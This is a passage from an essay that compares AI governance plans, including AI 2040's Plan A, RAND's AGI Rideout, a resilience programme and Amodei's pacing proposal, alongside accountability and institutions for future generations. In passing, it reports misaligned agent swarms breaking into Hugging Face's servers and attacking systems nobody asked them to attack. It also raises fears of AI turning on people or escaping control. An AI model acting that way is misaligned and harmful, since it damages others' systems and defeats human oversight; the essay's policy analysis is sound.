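The delay of the high-risk duties can be read as a new parliament using its right to correct what it inherited, or as presentism. The Commission said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and companies can hardly follow unfinished standards. Critics saw presentism because companies saved money at once, while people whom an AI system wrongly rejects for a job or a loan lost protection they had been promised. Both readings may be partly right. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026)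 gives new dates that are 16 and 12 months later than the old ones. The Omnibus took effect only six days before the first of the delayed duties would have begun, so companies that had prepared on time had already paid to do so. The legislators did not simply weaken the Act, since the Omnibus also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026.

The Omnibus also shows that a parliament can pass AI legislation quickly when it wants to. It went from proposal to law in about eight months, compared with more than three years for the original Act, although postponing duties is much easier than writing them. Ministers who want to bypass parliament because democratic procedure is too slow for AI should first have to show that parliament could not act as quickly on an urgent safety measure.

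### Judging planners afterwards

Suppose the invented government trusts the long forecast and waits, but transformative AI arrives in the fourth year and the country scores 10. The people running an inquiry in year six will know this and will find it hard to imagine not having known. In experiments in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who know how an event turned out overestimate how likely it had seemed beforehand.

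Hainz asks on what basis policymakers should be held accountable for decisions whose long-term effects they could hardly have predicted. One proposal in his paper, as Sardo and colleagues summarise it, is to judge them by the principles they followed instead of by outcomes. An inquiry would then examine whether the ministers had followed sound principles given what they knew, for example by listening to both groups of forecasters. Honest officials would not be blamed for bad luck, and a careless minister who ignored the short forecast because she found it depressing would get no credit if she happened to govern in the Late world.

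The proposal needs a limit, because a minister could follow admirable principles and still fail to look for evidence that was easy to find. An inquiry should also ask what she could have found out at the time. Given the long forecast, she was right to prefer waiting to licensing, but the standby plan was better than either. If nobody in her ministry had looked for a third option, the inquiry could fairly blame her for that, whatever happened later.

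If planners publish, when they adopt a plan, their forecasts, their reasons and the options they rejected, others can later judge their decisions. This is especially important for long plans, because the people responsible may have retired or died by the time anyone can judge the results.

Moral hindsight is harder to deal with. Later generations may condemn a plan for values that were common when it was written, perhaps because it ignored the interests of AI systems or animals. Not knowing future moral opinion partly excuses the planners, but less so if their contemporaries had already raised the objection, as opponents of slavery had when the American constitution was written. A planner can at least record which objections she heard and why she rejected them.

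### Giving later generations a voice

Some reformers want to reserve seats in parliament for representatives of the future. In one proposal, each citizen would have a second vote for candidates who speak for future people, and those elected could delay legislation. Thompson thinks such schemes fail because future people cannot hold anyone to account, and because the number of seats would be arbitrary. He prefers an independent body modelled on the tribunes of ancient Rome, who defended the common people and could veto laws. Tremmel (2021), in *The Four-Branches Model of Government*, also argues for offices that represent future citizens, but thinks their design must vary by country because political traditions differ.

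A few countries have created offices to represent future generations. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001 and left the post empty after the first holder's term ended in 2006. Hungary elected an ombudsman for future generations in 2008, then made the post subordinate to a general ombudsman in 2012. Since 2016, Wales has had a commissioner who can review public bodies and make recommendations but cannot block their decisions. In 2019 the Welsh government abandoned a motorway that the commissioner had opposed, but the First Minister cited its cost as well as the environment, so it is hard to tell how much she influenced the decision. These cases suggest that governments may not keep an office that annoys them, and that the offices they do keep may have little power.

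Citizens' assemblies are made up of ordinary people chosen largely by lot. Thompson notes that they can more plausibly stand in for the ordinary citizens of the future than a commission of experts, which is unlike the people it is meant to represent. Assembly members also do not have to seek re-election. Thompson's main example is the assembly that considered electoral reform in the Canadian province of British Columbia. Its proposal won almost 58 per cent of the vote in a 2005 referendum but failed because the government had required 60 per cent.

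Some experimental evidence suggests that people decide differently when someone represents future generations. In *Negotiating with the future* (2017), Kamijo and colleagues had small groups play a game in which they could take more money for themselves and leave less for later groups. When one member was assigned to represent later groups, 60 per cent of groups made the sustainable choice, compared with 28 per cent without a representative. A laboratory game with small sums is very different from a vote on AI licensing, but the effect is large, and an assembly could easily copy the method by asking some members to argue as citizens of 2060.

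Sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless parliament renews it, are the modern form of Jefferson's idea. González-Ricoy rejects them for constitutional provisions because people need stable and predictable rules, and prefers regular constitutional conventions. The case for them is stronger for ordinary AI laws, since a rule based on the technology of 2026 may make little sense by 2031. But an expiry date also favours whoever gains from inaction, so AI companies could end a licensing law just by delaying the vote to renew it. The law could instead require parliament to debate it every five years, but stay in force unless a majority votes to change it.

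The right remedy also depends on the forecast. A country that expects transformative AI within five years would gain little from a commissioner who spends the first two years hiring staff. The country could convene a citizens' assembly within months, while parliament drafts the law, and put an expiry date on any emergency powers. If transformative AI is 30 years away, a commissioner has time to build a reputation, and the greater risk is that a government abolishes the office before it is needed.

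## How four current plans use forecasts

Four plans published in 2025 and 2026 are based on sharply different expectations of AI. One proposes a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost every mental task) until 2040. Another aims to keep the two countries out of a war while AI develops. The other two would strengthen society's defences against people who misuse AI, and slow down the companies that build it.

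The same questions apply to each plan. What does it assume about when transformative AI will arrive and how fast it will develop, and which measures would fail if those assumptions are wrong? What evidence does it offer that the measures would work? Could anyone undo them? Who would authorise them, and for how long?

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project followed *AI 2027* with *AI 2040*, a scenario it describes as a recommendation and not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments did nothing, but they delay it by ten years. The researchers think people can slow superintelligence but not prevent it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

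In the story, AI dominates the American election of 2028 and the new president has five options. Daniel Kokotajlo went through them in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026. The president could let the companies race (Plan D), use up America's lead over China on safeguards that cost a few months at most (Plan C), or do that while also sabotaging Chinese AI (Plan B). Plan S shuts development down. Under Plan A, the two countries agree to go on more slowly and to check on each other. The deal has four principles:

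- Governments ban rapid intelligence explosions, so that AI progresses at a more ordinary pace.
- Developers publish what happens in their research data centres, including training methods, but keep customers' conversations private.
- Companies in several countries are free to catch up with the leaders.
- If the deal breaks down, the two sides lose the computing capacity built since it began.

The last principle exists because a renewed race would otherwise be faster than the original one. Kokotajlo thinks companies might by then have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. If the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, the rate Epoch AI gives, a tenfold increase takes about two years and a hundredfold increase about four. To prevent a faster race, each side could hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres, or America could build its new centres in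 Mongolia and China in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without bloodshed.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains how the governments would find the chips. Only a few companies design or make them, so inspectors could follow new ones from the factory. Most existing chips sit in data centres too large to hide, and inspectors could use sales records to find many of the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could trace 98.5 per cent of the chips. The governments would move the traced chips to licensed sites open to both sides' auditors.

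The contributor also argues that the slowdown should not last too long, because arms agreements break down (the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years) and a secret project using the missing 1.5 per cent of chips might succeed after somewhat more than a decade. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, cites the AI Futures Project's own estimate of a roughly 48 per cent chance that the agreement collapses or is seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, it is about 6 per cent a year, and the chance of the deal surviving intact for 20 years is 0.52², or 27 per cent. Even so, Plan A would let the pause continue until researchers solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend.

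Plan A depends on AI arriving soon, but not before its deal can start. In July, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. The president in the scenario takes office in January 2029, and the monitoring equipment needs one to two years of development. By November the AI Futures Project expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so on its current forecast the deal would start at least a year late. Kokotajlo had already changed his mind about the order of events, and now thinks America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. This could begin sooner, and Chinese progress depends largely on American progress. If AI progress stalls instead, the ban on intelligence explosions does no harm, but companies will have given up trade secrets and submitted to inspections for little benefit.

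The evidence is strongest for counting chips and much weaker for how governments would behave. The scenario puts the chance that a covert Chinese project would succeed at less than 10 per cent, and concludes that China would not try. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China would gain by signing and cheating even if the project failed, because the deal would slow America down. The scenario's argument that China would sign relies on much the same fact, since a country that is losing a race should welcome an enforced tie. American politicians may refuse the deal for that reason.

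Governments could in principle reverse the growth in computing power, but they could not take back ten years of published research. Nor could they easily restore the old economy if, as in the scenario, only 8 per cent of people had jobs by 2036 or 2037. The American president and the Chinese government would authorise the deal, and each country would regulate its own companies. America will have three presidential terms between 2029 and 2040, so at least one new president would have to honour a predecessor's agreement.

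Friedman's main criticism is that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy cannot simply assume the political change the policy depends on. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that the plan explains in detail how each government would watch and threaten the other's computers, but has no procedures for making decisions. Kokotajlo's picture of the deal partly addresses this, with hundreds of officials in constant contact, like the American and Soviet staffs who planned the war against Germany together. But those staffs shared a goal, and American and Chinese regulators might not agree on whether a new AI system was safe.

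The authors give Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Friedman cites estimates of 3 to 15 per cent from individual authors, and Timewell reports that the document was still changing in late September. Even if the plan happens, Kokotajlo sees about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe. He defends it as the least bad plan he knows, and says planning is worthwhile even though no plan survives intact. He also thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions. If the risk of catastrophe without Plan A is, say, 50 per cent, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of the deal lowers the overall risk only to between 48 and 43 per cent. Much of the plan's practical value may therefore lie in measures a government could adopt without the deal, such as chip tracking and whistleblower protection.

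### AGI Rideout

David Frelinger and Karl Mueller, who wrote RAND's *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (April 2026), are less confident than Kokotajlo that anyone can set the pace of AI development. In a podcast for RAND (2026), they compared the American position to shooting rapids on an unmapped river. They said that the technology has great momentum, that the government has limited influence over it and cannot see far ahead, and that surviving is a large part of success. They use AGI loosely, for AI that is at least as good as people at a fairly wide range of functions and can improve itself with little human involvement.

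Frelinger and Mueller expect AI to develop unevenly across fields, so the transition may last much longer than some people imagine, and they do not base their strategy on an arrival date. During the transition, they want the United States to become more resilient and adaptable and, above all, to avoid a ruinous war with China. They think the danger comes partly from expectations. If both governments believe that the first country to reach AGI will dominate the world, either might do something drastic in response to a rumour.

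They take both the name and their evidence from the history of nuclear weapons. In the 1950s American planners feared a surprise attack that would destroy their arsenal. By the late 1960s both superpowers had enough weapons that could survive a first strike, such as missiles on submarines, so neither had to act within minutes in a crisis, and a mistake was less likely to be fatal. Frelinger and Mueller want leaders to have the same freedom to wait when they hear of a rival's AI breakthrough. The precedent shows that resilience can calm a rivalry, but it is a single case, and it is not obvious what the AI equivalent of a missile submarine would be.

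Kokotajlo also points out that a country's nuclear weapons are very unlikely to go off by accident, whereas its AI systems might turn against it. Mueller says that he and Frelinger are mainly concerned with geopolitics and that there are other worries about AI. Two governments could follow Mueller and Frelinger's advice perfectly and stay at peace, but still lose control of their own AI systems.

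The strategy would also fail if a lead of a few months gave one country permanent dominance, because the other country could not safely wait. If AGI comes late or never, little is lost, since countries have plenty of other reasons to avoid war and withstand cyberattacks. The American government could start the strategy without a treaty, but a later administration could abandon it just as easily, which is a weakness because the strategy has to last through a transition of unknown length.

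Plan A most directly challenges the premise that governments have little control. If governments can find nearly all the chips, the speed of AI development is partly their choice, and those that plan to ride it out are giving up too early. Frelinger and Mueller could answer that governments able to count the chips may still be unwilling to switch them off. The low odds Plan A gives itself support that answer.

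### Resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue against using extinction probabilities in policy, expect much slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, mainly because it takes time for companies to turn new methods into products and for organisations to change how they work. Safety concerns slow adoption further. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate when its developer tested it, but missed two thirds of cases in use. Among other faults, it used antibiotic prescriptions as a predictor of sepsis. Although 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

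They present this as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. In another essay, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they set out what governments should do about misuse. Security experts would use AI to look for weaknesses in schools, hospitals and power grids, with rewards for anyone who reports a flaw. Companies that make synthetic biological material would screen orders more carefully, and officials would track access to dangerous substances. Governments would build early warning systems and pass information quickly to organisations at risk.

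Rapid AI progress would weaken only part of the argument for this programme. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their case for resilience depends on whether defenders can gain as much from a new capability as attackers do. If AI advances quickly, securing hospitals will still be useful, although there will be less time to do it. A lasting advantage for attackers would be a more serious problem for the programme. Kokotajlo thinks they may have one in biology, where a single terrorist with a good enough pathogen might be impossible to stop.

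The evidence comes mainly from computer security. When worms began to spread across the internet, companies improved browsers and operating systems, fixed flaws faster and paid people to report them, but nobody restricted access to computers. Automated tools have long found vulnerabilities on a scale no person could match. These tools were free to everyone, yet defenders benefited because they had better access to the systems they were testing. This approach has succeeded, though the authors admit that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. The comparison is also limited because the older tools did not choose targets, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers two months after the essay attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack.

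Most of these measures are easy to reverse, since a government can stop paying for them. Putting them in place is harder, because Congress has to provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals and schools have to act over several years. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the American government is bad at this kind of work. So their plan, too, depends on a political improvement that nobody has shown how to bring about, though a smaller one than an alliance with China.

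The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs but not about safety. He argues that AI is abnormal because it develops dangerous abilities that even its makers do not foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary government action, including keeping some products off the market. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the May essay that an intervention is more extraordinary the more it restricts people before harm has occurred, burdens those who did not cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. Strict licensing in the invented country would do the first two, but it would not bypass normal lawmaking if parliament passed it.

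Narayanan and Kapoor reply to Thompson that such controls take great effort and break easily. Nuclear non-proliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although enriched uranium was at least hard to get. They see no comparable bottleneck for AI. Rivals can match the leading systems within months, so a government that wanted to stop a dangerous capability from spreading would have to keep adding restrictions. They recall that the American government once opened a criminal investigation into a programmer for releasing the kind of encryption software that now protects online banking. This is a strong argument against permanently banning a capability, but a much weaker one against a short delay. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare.

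### Pacing the frontier

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

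Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so they could check whether it keeps its safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In November 2026, he turned this proposal into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), with independent testing, risk assessments and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

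Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger. How much companies must slow down to gain that time depends on how close the critical level is. If it is *T* months away at the present pace, gaining *G* months means working at *T* / (*T* + *G*) of that pace:

| Critical level at present pace | Pace needed to gain one year | Pace needed to gain two years |
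|---|---:|---:|
| 12 months away | One half | One third |
| 6 months away | One third | One fifth |

METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, so halving its present pace would only return it to the earlier one. That seems compatible with Amodei's remark that progress will still seem fast. Slowing to one fifth of the present pace would give up far more progress, and his range of six to 12 months does not rule it out.

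If Amodei is wrong and the danger is further off, the evaluators are still useful, but a general slowdown delays the benefits. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so some patients would die before the delayed cures arrived. If he is right about the timing of the danger, most of the plan may come too late. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he concedes laws take time and wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime. Anthropic could take only the first step on its own, and by November it had begun working with embedded evaluators.

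He cites a precedent for the evaluators in banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. He argues that more time would help because researchers can now study deception and cheating in systems capable of both, which they could not do in 2023, when others first proposed a pause. This is a good reason to expect useful research, but it does not show whether one year would be enough. Kokotajlo doubts that even a decade would be enough if people had to do the work without AI.

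Companies could authorise the first step themselves, but Amodei says some kinds of coordination between them are legally difficult and need government support. The steps are easy to reverse, perhaps too easy. Anthropic has dropped one pledge to pause, and it could withdraw an evaluator's pass.

Other AI companies responded warmly but vaguely. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed about pacing and promised to admit evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan, and that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back what they developed. Governments were less receptive.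 The blogger Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump refused a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance.

Zvi Mowshowitz gives the most detailed criticism in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He supports nearly all the proposed rules but doubts that they would constrain companies much, because a company could write a risk report that satisfied the law and revealed little. He also says that evaluators have not received the full access they were promised, since companies want to protect their intellectual property. Amodei had partly anticipated this criticism by asking for independent audits and saying that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone.

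Mowshowitz also questions Amodei's rejection of a pause. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how the company would discover that it was wrong, so Amodei has named a response but not what adaptive planning calls a trigger.

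### The four plans compared

| | Plan A | AGI Rideout | Resilience | Pacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival and speed | Superintelligence in 2030 unless governments act | Unknown date, uneven and perhaps long transition | Economic effects over decades | Dangerous swarms possible in 6 to 12 months |
| What breaks it | AI arrives before the deal, or a party leaves | A short lead brings lasting dominance | Attackers keep the advantage, or AI escapes control | Laws come too late, or rivals do not slow down |
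| Evidence | Chip counts, models and arms control | Nuclear history | History of computer security | Bank supervision and recent incidents |
| Reversible? | Computing power yes, published research no | Yes | Mostly | Yes, including by the companies |
| Who authorises it | American and Chinese governments, then others | American government | Congress, agencies and many organisations | Companies first, then governments |
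| Period | About ten years | As long as the transition lasts | Years, with no end date | One to two extra years |

Several measures appear in more than one plan despite the opposed forecasts. Kokotajlo, Amodei, and Narayanan and Kapoor all want outsiders to know more about what AI companies are doing. Narayanan and Kapoor say that people with "normal" and "abnormal" views of AI already agree on transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. Preparing society for attacks is central to Rideout and the resilience programme, and is compatible with the other two plans. Plan A, Rideout and Amodei's third step all need American and Chinese officials to talk, and Amodei welcomed the hotline for AI incidents that the two governments had agreed on.

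This overlap is some evidence that the measures are robust, because people who expect very different futures arrived at them separately. Most of the measures are also close to the policies that Sarma and colleagues recommend for any timeline. But planners can use the same word for different measures. In Plan A, "transparency" means that anyone in the world can read how a company trains its AI. For Amodei, it mostly means giving selected evaluators access while protecting trade secrets.

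The plans conflict most obviously over whether to slow down the leading companies. Amodei disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly because their forecasts differ. Narayanan and Kapoor think the benefits and risks of AI come mostly from its use, so the speed of research matters little, whereas Amodei thinks AI research is starting to feed on itself. Evidence about how much AI speeds up research could bring them closer. Frelinger and Mueller are doubtful because they think governments may be unable to slow AI even if they should. A better estimate of when transformative AI will arrive would not settle whether governments can slow it.

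Plan A and the resilience programme also disagree about the effect of controls. Plan A argues that chips are the bottleneck and that a secret project would need more than a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor see no real bottleneck and expect rivals to catch up within months. They disagree partly because they have different situations in mind. Rivals catch up in months today, when they can buy chips and use published models, whereas under Plan A inspectors would track the chips. Both sides accept that better algorithms and cheaper hardware make controls less effective over time. Researchers could narrow the dispute by measuring how much computing power it takes to reproduce a leading system one, two and three years after its release.

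Kokotajlo and Amodei have similar forecasts but disagree about China. Plan A lets Chinese companies catch up, because Kokotajlo fears a monopoly on AI in any country, including his own. Amodei wants to keep restricting China's access to chips so that democracies stay ahead. They differ partly over whether China would keep an agreement, but mainly over values, since Kokotajlo is more afraid of concentrated power and Amodei is more afraid of authoritarian power. Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's remaining disagreement with people who want strict controls is also about values. Narayanan and Kapoor would demand a strong justification before a government restricted companies for harms that other people might cause, even if those harms were likely to come soon.
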